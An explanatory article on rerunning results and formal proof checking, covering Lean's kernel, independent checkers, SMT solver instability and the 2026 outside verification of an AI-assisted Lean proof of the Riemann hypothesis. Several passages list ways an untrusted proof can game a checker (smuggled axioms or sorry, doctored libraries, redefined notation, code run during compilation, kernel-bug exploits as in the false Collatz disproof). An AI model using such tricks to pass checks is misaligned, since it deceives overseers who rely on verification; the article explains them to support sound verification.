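# Rerunning a proof check compared with results that cannot be repeated exactly

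## What counts as rerunning a result

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in enough detail that a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released one for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same output file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A company that has launched a product can publish its plan and sales figures, but nobody can rerun the launch in the same shops with the same customers still unaware of the product.

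To rerun (or replay) a result is to repeat a recorded computation on the same inputs and compare the new output with the old. This matters most to an overseer, a person or body that must decide whether to accept work it did not do. A rerun lets the overseer check part of that work instead of relying on the worker's report. How much it can check depends on what it reruns and how closely a second run can match the first.

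### Four grades of repetition

The strictest standard is an output identical in every bit. Reproducible Builds, a project driven largely by people who maintain Linux software, applies it to compiled programs. Under its *Definitions*, a build qualifies if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. In practice, people compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents; changing one bit changes the hash. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted a 64-character hash for an exported proof of about 62 gigabytes, so two people can confirm that they have the same file by comparing 64 characters. Only a deterministic computation, one that gives the same output every time under the same inputs and conditions, can reliably meet this standard.

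Many numerical computations do not repeat exactly, so a checker accepts results that agree within a tolerance, the largest difference allowed. When a machine splits a long sum among many processors, for example, rounding can change the last digits from run to run. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) treats such slightly different outputs as equally credible approximations, provided the source of the differences is understood. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) reran analyses from published papers. They counted a claim as approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15% of the original and any p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) came within .05. Under that rule, an effect of 0.36 in the rerun is close enough to a published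 effect of 0.40, but 0.30 is not. Every rerun has to be compared with the original, because if each only had to match the one before it, small permitted differences could add up to a large one.

Some computations use chance on purpose, so the most we can usually ask is that two runs have the same statistical distribution. Suppose a program simulates 6,000 rolls of a fair die and counts the sixes. One run might give 1,012 and the next 981, and neither is an error, since about 19 runs in 20 should land between 943 and 1,057. A count of 1,200 would be strong evidence that somebody had changed the program. A weakness of this grade is that someone who made up the figure 1,010 without running anything would pass the test. The grade also depends on what the programmer recorded. Random numbers on a computer usually come from a formula with a starting value called a seed, and if the programmer records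 the seed and keeps the software unchanged, the same simulation can become repeatable to the bit.

Results that cannot be repeated at all, such as the product launch, are at the bottom. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, cites the scientific case of epidemiological studies that rely on data from an infectious outbreak. Analysts can rerun every calculation on the case counts, but not the outbreak itself, because its starting conditions are gone.

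### What researchers call these things

Researchers distinguish three ways of checking a published study, which *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as follows. A computational reproduction runs the original code on the original data to see whether it produces the published numbers. A robustness check keeps the data but makes other defensible choices in the analysis, such as adding a control variable or dropping outliers. A replication repeats the study with newly collected data.

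Only computational reproduction is a rerun. A robustness check changes the program and a replication changes the inputs, so either can give a different answer even if the original calculation was correct. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) warns that a successful reproduction does not by itself imply a successful replication.

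Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Barba sorted the literature into authors who use the two words interchangeably, authors who call rerunning old data and code "reproducing", and authors who call it "replicating". Political scientists have tended to use "replication" for everything. The Center for Open Science, which now wants stricter usage, admits that it once ran "reproducibility projects" that collected new data.

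Computing has the most confusing history of these terms. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked, took its vocabulary from the science of physical measurement, and its definitions were the opposite of those in most other fields. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society swapped them that year. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means that another team got the result using the authors' own materials, while the same badge from 2021 means that another team built its materials independently. A reader who does not look up the version number will confuse the two, although they represent very different amounts of evidence.

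### What any rerun needs

A rerun needs the inputs, the program, the environment it ran in, enough computing power, and a rule for comparing the outputs.

Inputs can be missing because authors did not share them. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* reports in its final published figures that data were available for only 144 of 600 sampled papers. Inputs can also change under the same name. The National Academies note that many of the large databases economists use grow continuously, so the same query submitted on two dates returns two different datasets. An economist who saved only the query therefore no longer has the data used in the original analysis.

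Results are harder to reproduce without the original code. *The reliability of replications* (2025) describes an experiment in which 85 teams tried to reproduce one study of immigration and policy preferences. The organisers randomly gave each team either the original code or only a description of the methods and results. Teams with the code matched 76.9% of the numerical results to the second decimal place, compared with 48.1% for teams without it. Because the assignment was random, the gap is good evidence that written descriptions of an analysis leave out things that matter. Researchers often leave readers with only the description. When a team asked researchers for the analysis code behind more than 1,000 articles based on a large European survey, 35% supplied it, according to AlphaGalileo's *Improving reproducibility of social science research*.

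The environment means the operating system, the hardware and the exact versions of all other software the program calls on. *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) points out that it is sometimes impossible to find out which versions a developer originally used. Using newer software does not always help. The Riemann proof used version 4.33.1 of Lean, and when Sutherland tried a checker bundled with version 4.36.0, it could not read the older core library. The proof was not at fault, since a checker built for the right version accepted all 175,187 of its modules.

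The main recipe on Sutherland's page for repeating the check requires roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk, which rules out an ordinary laptop, although one of the independent checkers needs only about half the memory. Five modules at first hit one checker's built-in limit on the number of steps but passed once Sutherland raised it.

In cases like these the rerun produced no verdict, which is different from a negative one. An overseer has to distinguish the two, but reproducibility statistics often combine them. Miske and colleagues, for example, counted seven papers as failures because the available materials were insufficient to finish the attempt. That is reasonable for measuring whether readers can rely on being able to check a paper, but it does little to show whether those seven papers contain wrong numbers.

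Finally, a rerun needs a rule for comparing outputs. People tend to forget it because it is trivial for identical files, but in other cases it can decide the result. In the 85-team experiment, the group that had the code succeeded 95.7% of the time if success meant the same sign and the same side of the p-value cutoff, and 76.9% of the time if it meant matching to two decimals. Replications are far more sensitive to the rule. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied thirteen methods of judging success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the outputs can therefore largely determine the verdict, so the rule should be recorded before the rerun starts.

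### A repeatable result can be wrong

Here is a complete program in the language Python:

```
a = 2
b = 2
print(a, "+", b, "= 5")
```

A Python program that prints "2 + 2 = 5" will print the same thing tomorrow on any computer that runs Python, and the hashes of the outputs will agree. The repetition is perfect, but a rerun only compares an output with an earlier one, so it doesn't reveal that both are false.

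Published research contains less obvious versions of this program. Brodeur and colleagues examined 110 recent articles from leading economics and political science journals and could computationally reproduce the results about 85% of the time. Yet they found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, and they think the true share is higher. The worst errors included large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabeled main treatment variable. Rerunning the code repeats these errors, but a rerun package also lets reproducers read the code, which is how they catch many of them.

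Writing the analysis again from scratch is a stronger test, because a second programmer is less likely to make the same mistake. Some of the teams did this in different statistical software. In 23 such attempts, they found major differences for three studies and minor differences for ten.

Proof checking is largely an exception, because the program being rerun is itself a test of correctness. It reports whether each step of the proof follows from the rules of the logic. Most software has no such built-in link between getting the same output and getting the right one. But a checker may have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Like the three-line program, it will then give the same wrong answer on every machine. A valid proof of a statement that its author did not mean to prove will also pass every time.

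A result is not suspect just because it cannot be repeated. A company's sales figures from its launch week may be exactly right, but an overseer has to confirm them by some means other than launching the product again.

### Rerunning the product or the process

So far "the result" has meant the product somebody hands over, such as a proof, a compiled program, or a table of estimates. A product and the process that made it can differ greatly in how repeatable they are.

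The Riemann proof clearly shows the difference between repeating a search and rerunning a check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge discovered the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account that the search began in a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A second search with the same model would probably take another route and might not find a proof. This does not affect checking the proof, because the file contains everything the checker uses.

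With software, people can sometimes repeat a process without getting an identical result. For example, a build that stamps today's date into its output produces a slightly different file each day. Malka and colleagues call a program rebuildable if people can still compile it from its source, even if the result differs from the original. Contributors to Reproducible Builds have argued over whether "reproducible" describes the build process or the finished file. The notes in the project's *Collaborative Working Sessions* record a preference for applying it to the process.

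Anyone with access to a trained AI model can copy its file of learned numbers exactly and confirm the copy by its hash, but repeating the training run that produced the file is far more expensive and may not produce the same numbers. Similarly, a colleague can recompute a table from an experiment's saved data in minutes, but a second round of the experiment would involve different participants and count as a replication.

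Which of the two an overseer should try to rerun depends on the question. Checking a proof is enough to learn whether the theorem is true, but it can't show whether an AI system kept to its permitted tools while searching for the proof. Similarly, rerunning a survey's analysis can't show whether the respondents existed, because the table will match the published one even if the answers were invented.

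## Why a proof checker returns the same verdict every time

A proof checker computes a function. Its inputs are a statement, a proposed proof, the axioms and definitions that the proof may use, and the rules of the logic:

check(statement, proof, axioms and definitions, rules) → accept or reject

A proof checker returns the same verdict on the same file every time because its inputs do not include the time, a random number, a web page or a measurement, any of which could differ between runs. Multiplying 89 by 97 always gives 8,633 for the same reason. If two people check the same file and get opposite answers, either a computer has malfunctioned or they were running different functions.

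Real checkers depart from this ideal, mostly because they can run out of time or memory and because people keep changing the software around them. Following one small proof from start to finish makes it easier to see where that matters.

### One theorem, from script to kernel

Take the theorem that if P is true, and P implies Q, then Q is true. Henrik Böving, who develops checking tools for Lean, posted it as a test case in *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum. In Lean, somebody could prove it like this:

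```
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := by
  intro P Q hp hpq
  exact hpq hp
```

The top line names the theorem `mp` and states that for all propositions P and Q, if P holds and P implies Q, then Q holds. The other two lines are the proof script, whose commands tell Lean how to build a proof. The `intro` command introduces the two propositions and names the two assumptions, `hp` for "P is true" and `hpq` for "P implies Q". The `exact` command finishes the proof by applying `hpq` to `hp`.

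Lean then translates the script into a much simpler core language, a stage that Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* calls elaboration. The result is the proof term, the complete low-level proof object:

```
fun (P : Prop) (Q : Prop) (hp : P) (hpq : P → Q) => hpq hp
```

Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as a value of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function, in the programmer's sense, that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Checking a proof is then the same kind of job as checking that a program doesn't pass text to a function that takes a number.

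The kernel, a small program that checks proof terms against the rules of the logic, does this job. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes the procedure. For `mp` it goes as follows:

1. The kernel confirms that no earlier theorem or definition has the name `mp`, and that the claimed statement is a proper statement with no undefined variables in it.
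2. It goes through the four inputs of the function, checks that each has a legitimate type, and records those types. P and Q are propositions, `hp` has type P, and `hpq` has type P → Q.
3. It reaches `hpq hp`. Since `hpq` has type P → Q, its input must have type P. The kernel compares this with the recorded type of `hp`, which is P. They match, so the result has type Q.
4. It puts the four inputs back in front of the result, which gives the type of the whole term: ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q.
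5. It compares that type with the statement in the file. They are the same, so it accepts.

These comparisons let the kernel reject faulty terms. If the term ended in `hpq hpq`, the kernel would compare P with P → Q at step 3 and reject it. If the term ended in just `hp`, every step inside it would be legal, but it would prove P instead of the theorem's conclusion, Q, so the kernel would reject it at step 5. In practice, Lean would normally report both mistakes before the kernel received the term.

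Longer proofs mostly add two kinds of work. When a term uses an earlier theorem, the kernel looks up the theorem's statement, having already checked its proof. When two expressions look different, the kernel may have to compute before it can compare them. The guide's example defines a function `plusOne` that adds 1 to a number, then states that `plusOne n` equals the successor of n. Unfolding the definition of `plusOne` turns one side into the other. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis involves many more steps of the same sort.

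The kernel also ignores the names that people give to variables. Inside a term it refers to each variable by a number for its position, so renaming `hp` to `x` throughout the script doesn't change what the kernel compares or the verdict it returns. In some other verification tools, renaming a variable can change the verdict.

### Why the search can be random

Lean users call the commands in a script tactics. The two above are simple, but a tactic can be an elaborate program that tries thousands of earlier theorems, makes random choices, or gets suggestions from an AI model. As with the Riemann proof, a second search might proceed differently or fail.

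How a proof was found doesn't affect the check, because the kernel receives only the finished term. Finding the factors of 8,633 by guessing might take an hour one time and two hours the next, but checking the answer only requires multiplying 89 by 97. According to Lean's documentation, a bug in a tactic therefore doesn't threaten the soundness of the system. A bad tactic can waste time or fail to find a proof, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false statement, so an overseer can accept a proof from an AI system it doesn't trust, provided the overseer runs the check itself.

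The design goes back to 1967, when the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing mathematics in enough detail for a computer to check it. Proof assistants that produce complete proofs in a small core language are now said to satisfy the de Bruijn criterion. The manual of Rocq, until recently called Coq, cites this criterion as the reason for separating its kernel from the rest of the system. De Bruijn expected such checking to change the work of journal referees. In a 1991 remark quoted in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025), he said that they "need not bother about correctness".

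In the 1970s Robin Milner and colleagues at Edinburgh achieved a similar result in a different way with a system called LCF. LCF had a protected data type for theorems, and only a few basic functions, corresponding to the rules of the logic, could create a value of that type. Even a complicated script had to use those functions to produce a theorem. HOL Light and Isabelle descend from LCF. Systems of this kind usually don't keep a full proof object, so rechecking a theorem means running its script again. Lean and Rocq store the proof term, so they can repeat the check without repeating the search.

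Keeping a kernel small takes continued effort. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4 to make it faster, for example by adding built-in arithmetic on large numbers, and the changes introduced some soundness bugs.

### Tools that check a proof again

Lean's editor displays a double blue check mark once the kernel has accepted a theorem. That is enough for everyday work when everyone involved is honest, but a Lean file can contain arbitrary code, including code that adds a theorem to Lean's internal list without sending it to the kernel.

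leanprover's *lean4checker* (2023), from the organisation that maintains Lean, catches this. When Lean compiles a file, it saves the theorems and their proof terms in a compiled file, and lean4checker replays the contents of that file through the kernel. By default it takes the imported libraries as given. With the option `--fresh` it replays those too, which can take much longer. Since it uses Lean's own kernel, it can't reveal a soundness bug in that kernel.

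A program called lean4export writes every definition, theorem and proof term to a text file in a neutral format, so that other software can read them without using Lean's kernel or any of its other code. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users don't have to trust the exporter, because if it wrote out the wrong theorem, the outside checker would display that theorem and the user could see the difference.

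Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, is one such outside program. Lean4Lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, reads Lean's compiled files directly. Carneiro timed it on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and the libraries Mathlib depends on. Lean4Lean took 58.79 minutes and the official kernel took 44.54, so a second program can recheck a very large body of mathematics in about an hour on one computer.

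Agreement between two checkers is stronger evidence the more differently they work. Lean4Lean closely follows the official kernel, doing the same things in the same order, and shares its data structure for expressions. Carneiro found that most of the oddities in one were also in the other. Agreement between these two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the official kernel and nanoda.

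Lean4Lean also has the advantage that its author can prove theorems about its code. Carneiro found a bug in Lean while trying to prove that one shortcut was safe. Lean stores a few summary numbers with each expression, and the kernel uses them to decide quickly whether the expression contains any variables. If an expression had about 17 million nested layers, one of these numbers overflowed. Lean printed an error message but carried on with the value zero, which meant that the expression had no variables. This made it possible to derive a contradiction. The developers have since fixed the bug, but the affected versions of Lean could have accepted a false theorem.

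Replaying a proof also does not show whether it proves the theorem that the overseer asked for. In an example from *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), one line makes the plus sign stand for multiplication, and the next proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this, since 1 × 0 is 0. But lean4checker also accepts it, and if a user asks Lean to print the theorem, the output is 1 + 0 = 0.

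Lean's *Comparator* deals with this by requiring a separately written statement. The overseer writes a challenge file, which in our example would contain the statement of `mp` with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. Whoever claims to have a proof supplies a solution file. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, a restricted area from which code should not be able to alter the challenge, and exports the result. It then checks that everything the statement refers to has the same definition in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The user can switch on nanoda as an additional check. Rute's trick would fail because the plus sign would refer to different things in the two files.

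Comparator alone can't verify solutions to challenges that leave a blank for the solver to fill in. Suppose the solver must state whether a conjecture is true or false and prove the answer. The solver could fill the blank with the conjecture itself, then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Lean's documentation says that such challenges always need a further check, possibly by a person.

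### What can change the verdict

A script is a set of instructions for particular versions of Lean and its libraries. If the maintainers of Mathlib rename a theorem or change how a tactic searches, an old script may stop working, even though the mathematics is as sound as before. A stored proof term is less fragile because it spells out every step. But it still refers to earlier definitions by name, and only compatible software can read the file.

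In the forum discussion, James Hanson tried to run Böving's example, `mp`, through Comparator and got an "incompatible header" error instead of a verdict. Böving explained that the exporter had to come from the same version of Lean as everything else. Hanson tried to use one version for everything, got the same error, and succeeded after going back to an older version. Kim Morrison then published matching releases of the exporter and Comparator. The lean4checker tool also rejects compiled files from a computer that uses a different library for large-number arithmetic.

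Limits on time and memory are harder to avoid. Lean's checking procedure would run forever on some terms, and Carneiro gives one a few lines long, so checkers need to stop at some point. Lean4Lean stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, which is enough for all of Mathlib. The test for whether two expressions are equal is also incomplete, so it sometimes fails on expressions that are equal. A checker can thus fail to accept a correct proof, and one with a different search order or a higher limit may accept it, as happened with parts of the Riemann proof. Such disagreement is fairly harmless for an overseer, because running out of time can turn an "accept" into no verdict but should never turn a "reject" into an "accept".

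Some proofs also require the kernel to rely on a compiled program. Proving that a large number is prime, for example, could take a long calculation, and compiling and running it is much faster than having the kernel work through it by its own rules. The verdict then depends on Lean's compiler and on any hand-written replacement code that the compiler uses. Carneiro calls the general feature "unsound by design". According to Lean's manual, external checkers cannot check such proofs because they have no access to the compiler. Users can detect these proofs by asking Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem, which will include `Lean.trustCompiler`. Mathlib avoids the feature completely.

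### When a rerun repeats the search

Verdicts vary most in verification tools that have no stored proof to check. Dafny and F\*, two languages for writing programs along with proofs that they work, turn each claim about a program into a logical formula that describes a counterexample. They pass the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the claim holds. The tool normally accepts the solver's result without checking a proof, so repeating the verification means running the search again.

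A solver's search for a proof can be sensitive to details that don't affect whether the claim is true. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured this on 17,043 formulas from six verification projects. They shuffled the order of each formula's assumptions, renamed its symbols, or changed the solver's random seed. They ran 60 copies of each formula for each kind of change, with a 60-second limit, and called a formula unstable if the solver succeeded on some copies but not consistently, using success rates of 5% and 95% as cutoffs.

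With the newest version of the solver Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the formulas were unstable. The share reached 5.0% in one project, a security program written in Dafny. A large project has thousands of formulas, so even a few percent means that developers regularly see proofs fail after edits that should not matter. When Zhou and colleagues raised the time limit to 150 seconds in two of the projects, the share stayed about the same.

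Upgrading the solver often made results less stable. Zhou and colleagues found 285 formulas that were stable under one version of Z3 and unstable under a version released about a year later. Of the 1,453 code changes between the two versions, two accounted for 192 of the 285 formulas. Together, those two changes added 26 lines and deleted 5. Both affected the order in which Z3 sorts the alternatives in an "or" statement, which makes no difference to the statement's meaning.

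Later measurements show that the size of the problem depends heavily on the tool and the task. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied Mariposa to projects in Verus, which verifies Rust programs. All 363 formulas in one project were stable, and only 5 of 1,472 in another were unstable. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026), Evans, Hansen and Shorter ran 60,000 reordered formulas through the solvers Z3 and cvc5 with a 20-minute limit. They chose some of the original formulas at random and others because at least one of the solvers had timed out on them.

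| Source of the formulas | Solver | Unstable, random sample | Unstable, hard formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs up to a fixed number of steps | Z3 | 8% | 29% |
| | cvc5 | 6% | 9% |
| Exploring the possible paths through a program | Z3 | 0% | 1% |
| | cvc5 | 9% | 7% |
| Annual solver competition | Z3 | 5% | 14% |
| | cvc5 | 6% | 12% |

The 29% comes from formulas selected for being hard, so it does not establish a typical rate. It is also not directly comparable with the Mariposa figures. When a solver finished every version of a formula, Evans and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the running times by their average. They called the formula unstable if they were 95% confident that this ratio, the coefficient of variation, was at least 1. By this definition, a formula whose versions take 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, is stable. Evans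 and colleagues admit the threshold is arbitrary. Still, slower formulas also varied more in relative terms, and some that took nearly 16 minutes in their original order took almost no time in another.

A solver can be deterministic, and the instability measured in these studies is not quite the same as random behavior. If the formula, solver version and random seed all stay the same, a solver should normally repeat the same steps. But renaming a variable can send its search down a different path, while the same change makes no difference to Lean's kernel. Fixing the random seed therefore solves only a small part of the problem. In the project with the most instability, shuffling exposed 36.9% of the unstable formulas that no other method found, and changing the seed exposed only 3.9%.

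Researchers have different views on how fundamental the instability of SMT solvers is. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues) attributes 78% of the instability in existing collections to irrelevant facts in the formulas, which a tool could filter out. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues) focuses on diagnosing and repairing individual failures. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues) suggests that the cause is often a fixable engineering fault rather than a basic limit of these solvers. The two small changes to Z3 support this view, at least for that episode, since Z3's developers traced a similar problem to the same changes and merged a fix.

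People can avoid most of the variation by changing how they store and run their proofs. The most effective step is to keep the proof term, so that nobody has to repeat the search. Some solvers can also write out a proof of their answer for a small checker to replay. Recording the exact versions of the proof assistant, its libraries and any solver stops upgrades from changing the result.

Counting steps instead of seconds also helps. A limit of 1,000 nested calls stops a check at the same point on an old laptop and on a fast server, while a limit of 60 seconds does not. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless used seconds in Mariposa because, they explain, solvers' own step counters often miss part of the work and the counts are not comparable between versions. A step limit is therefore reliable only when the version is also fixed. Even with these precautions, a computer may have too little memory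 or a hardware fault, but a run on a second machine would usually expose either problem.

### What an "accept" establishes

If Comparator accepts a solution to the `mp` challenge, this shows that the kernel accepted a proof of exactly the statement in the challenge file, using only the permitted axioms. To conclude that the theorem is true, we also have to assume that the kernel correctly implements Lean's logic, that Comparator and its sandbox worked, that the hardware did not fail, and that the logic is consistent.

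The last assumption has considerable support but not a complete proof. In earlier work, Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent. Carneiro has since found an error in one of that work's technical lemmas, but says that consistency does not depend on that lemma. The original argument no longer directly covers the current system because of changes made for Lean 4.

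Running nanoda as a second checker reduces the reliance on Lean's kernel, because a false theorem then passes only if both programs wrongly accept it. Proving the theorem again in another proof assistant also guards against a flaw in Lean's logic, but someone has to write the proof twice. Bernstein proved all the theorems of one paper in Lean and then again in HOL Light.

A "reject" establishes much less than an "accept". It means only that this checker did not accept this term. The statement may still be true, and a different proof of it may be correct.

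A proof checker can accept a proof of a formal statement that doesn't express what its author meant. For example, if someone verifying a sorting program states only that its output is in order, the checker will also accept a proof of that statement for a program that always returns an empty list.

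## How outsiders rechecked AI-written Lean proofs in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading figure in formal proof, discussed how far to trust such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard rejected the view that Lean code makes a paper certainly correct, and also the view that a recent bug in Lean makes the code nearly worthless. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions that Buzzard wants readers to ask about any AI-written Lean project:

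1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard noted in a post that nobody had yet run the tests systematically on many of the OpenAI papers. Eight days later, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and outsiders answered all four questions about it in about a day. An AI-assisted proof from July had failed on the fourth question.

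### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge's archive contained 175,187 Lean files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Outsiders had reasons to be careful, because Alpöge works at Anthropic, found the proof with Anthropic's model, and announced it one day after the company's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of that timing, but outsiders could check the proof without deciding whether that reading was right.

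Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran a series of checks on the day of the release and published the results and files as they came in. By 22:05 UTC Sutherland had finished these:

| Check | Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | 16:43 | No errors |
| Replay every compiled module through Lean's kernel | about 18:17 | No rejections |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | 19:05 | Accepted after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
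| Check the exported proof with con-leche | 21:19 | Accepted after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Compare the proved theorems with a separate challenge file | 21:19 | All five match |
| Check every compiled module with Lean4Lean | about 21:55 | No rejections |

A thread is a stream of instructions that a computer can run alongside others. Con-leche is a new checker that comes with a proof about its own code.

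Successful compilation alone is weak evidence that an untrusted Lean file contains a valid proof, because the file can run its own code during compilation. Each of the other checks prevents a particular way that a bad proof could be accepted.

An author can make any theorem compile by adding an axiom that asserts it, or by leaving the placeholder `sorry` in the proof, which Lean also records as an axiom. Sutherland therefore had Lean list the axioms that the five main theorems depend on, and found only the three standard ones that most Lean mathematics uses. Roughly, these allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an object from any nonempty collection, and to treat objects as equal when a chosen relation groups them together.

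An altered library could also change what a theorem means. If a doctored copy of Mathlib defined the zeta function as always 1, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivial to prove. Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies, and every byte matched.

The statement takes up only two lines of Lean code. It means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are excluded because they are already known to be zeros, and 1 is excluded because the true zeta function has no finite value there. The statement was already defined in Mathlib, and the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition carefully. The other four theorems state the analogous result for Dirichlet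 L-functions, a family of functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Some mathematicians use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a much broader claim, which Alpöge did not prove.

To check that the archive proved these statements rather than similar ones, Sutherland used a challenge file that contained only the five statements and imported only Mathlib. A separate project had generated its own challenge file, and the two files had the same hash. Con-leche then matched all five statements against the theorems in the archive.

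Two of the attempts produced no verdict because the copies of con-leche and con-ron (a related checker) that came with Lean 4.36.0 did not support one type definition in the proof. Sutherland got a verdict from a newer version of con-leche, and by the next day the communities could list con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof.

Over the following two days, volunteers filled some of the gaps. Code in the archive could in principle have interfered with the computer exporting the proof, so they repeated the build in a sandbox without network access and got exactly the same export. Maier also reports that one module compiles slightly differently each time, even when the proof hasn't changed. Anyone comparing only the compiled files would have seen a mismatch, even though the exports agreed.

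The sources conflict on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the export. On 21 November the communities wrote that it had, but Maier describes it as still running on the morning of 22 November, along with the kernel stages of Comparator. The official kernel had by then accepted every compiled module, so the disagreement concerns a second pass by the same kernel over the same proof in a different format. This pass was slow because the official kernel uses a single thread. Nanoda's run would have taken about a day and a half on a single thread.

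The theorem could be false only if the official kernel and several independently written ones all accepted a false step, or if the Mathlib definition were wrong in a way that its readers missed. Neither is likely, so the communities' declaration of full confidence in the proof seems justified.

### A checked proof that nobody can explain

The four-page note that Alpöge published with the archive describes the mathematics only in fragments. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to release it. According to Maier, Alpöge admits not having mastered large parts of the argument, and nobody can yet explain all of it.

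*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an outside study, divides the proof into 14 components and locates the main difficulty in one estimate about sums over primes. It also isolates the step that derives the Riemann hypothesis from that estimate, and two kernels separately accepted this step. A mathematician can therefore study the step as an ordinary theorem that assumes the estimate. The study covers 107 of the definitions and theorems in the proof's archive and leaves most of the archive unmapped.

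Releasing the long prose version might not have solved the problem, because a written argument and a Lean proof of the same theorem can differ. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The paper showed that the result's Lean proof did not correspond to its written proof. When the two differ like this, a successful Lean check is good evidence for the theorem but may be no evidence for the written argument.

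A second proof of the generalised hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Unlike Alpöge's proof, Masullo's draft can't be checked by running a program, but mathematicians can read it and argue about the reported problems. They will have to work much harder to learn from Alpöge's proof why the theorem is true.

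### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

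*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, explains how both checkers came to accept the false proof. The official kernel did not check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but it had a gap elsewhere. In the false proof, the part that the official kernel skipped held an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. An ordinary user would not have triggered the kernel's bug by accident, because Lean's front end catches the faulty expression. The proof bypassed the front end with code that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

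The developers repaired the bug quickly:

- About 21 July, nanoda's bug was already repaired, after a report by Jeremy Chen.
- On 22 July, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a different kernel bug. Lean's release notes (2026) credit Patrick Hulin, who found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On 25 July, Kumar published the false disproof.
- On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False`, a proposition from which every other statement follows, and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day.
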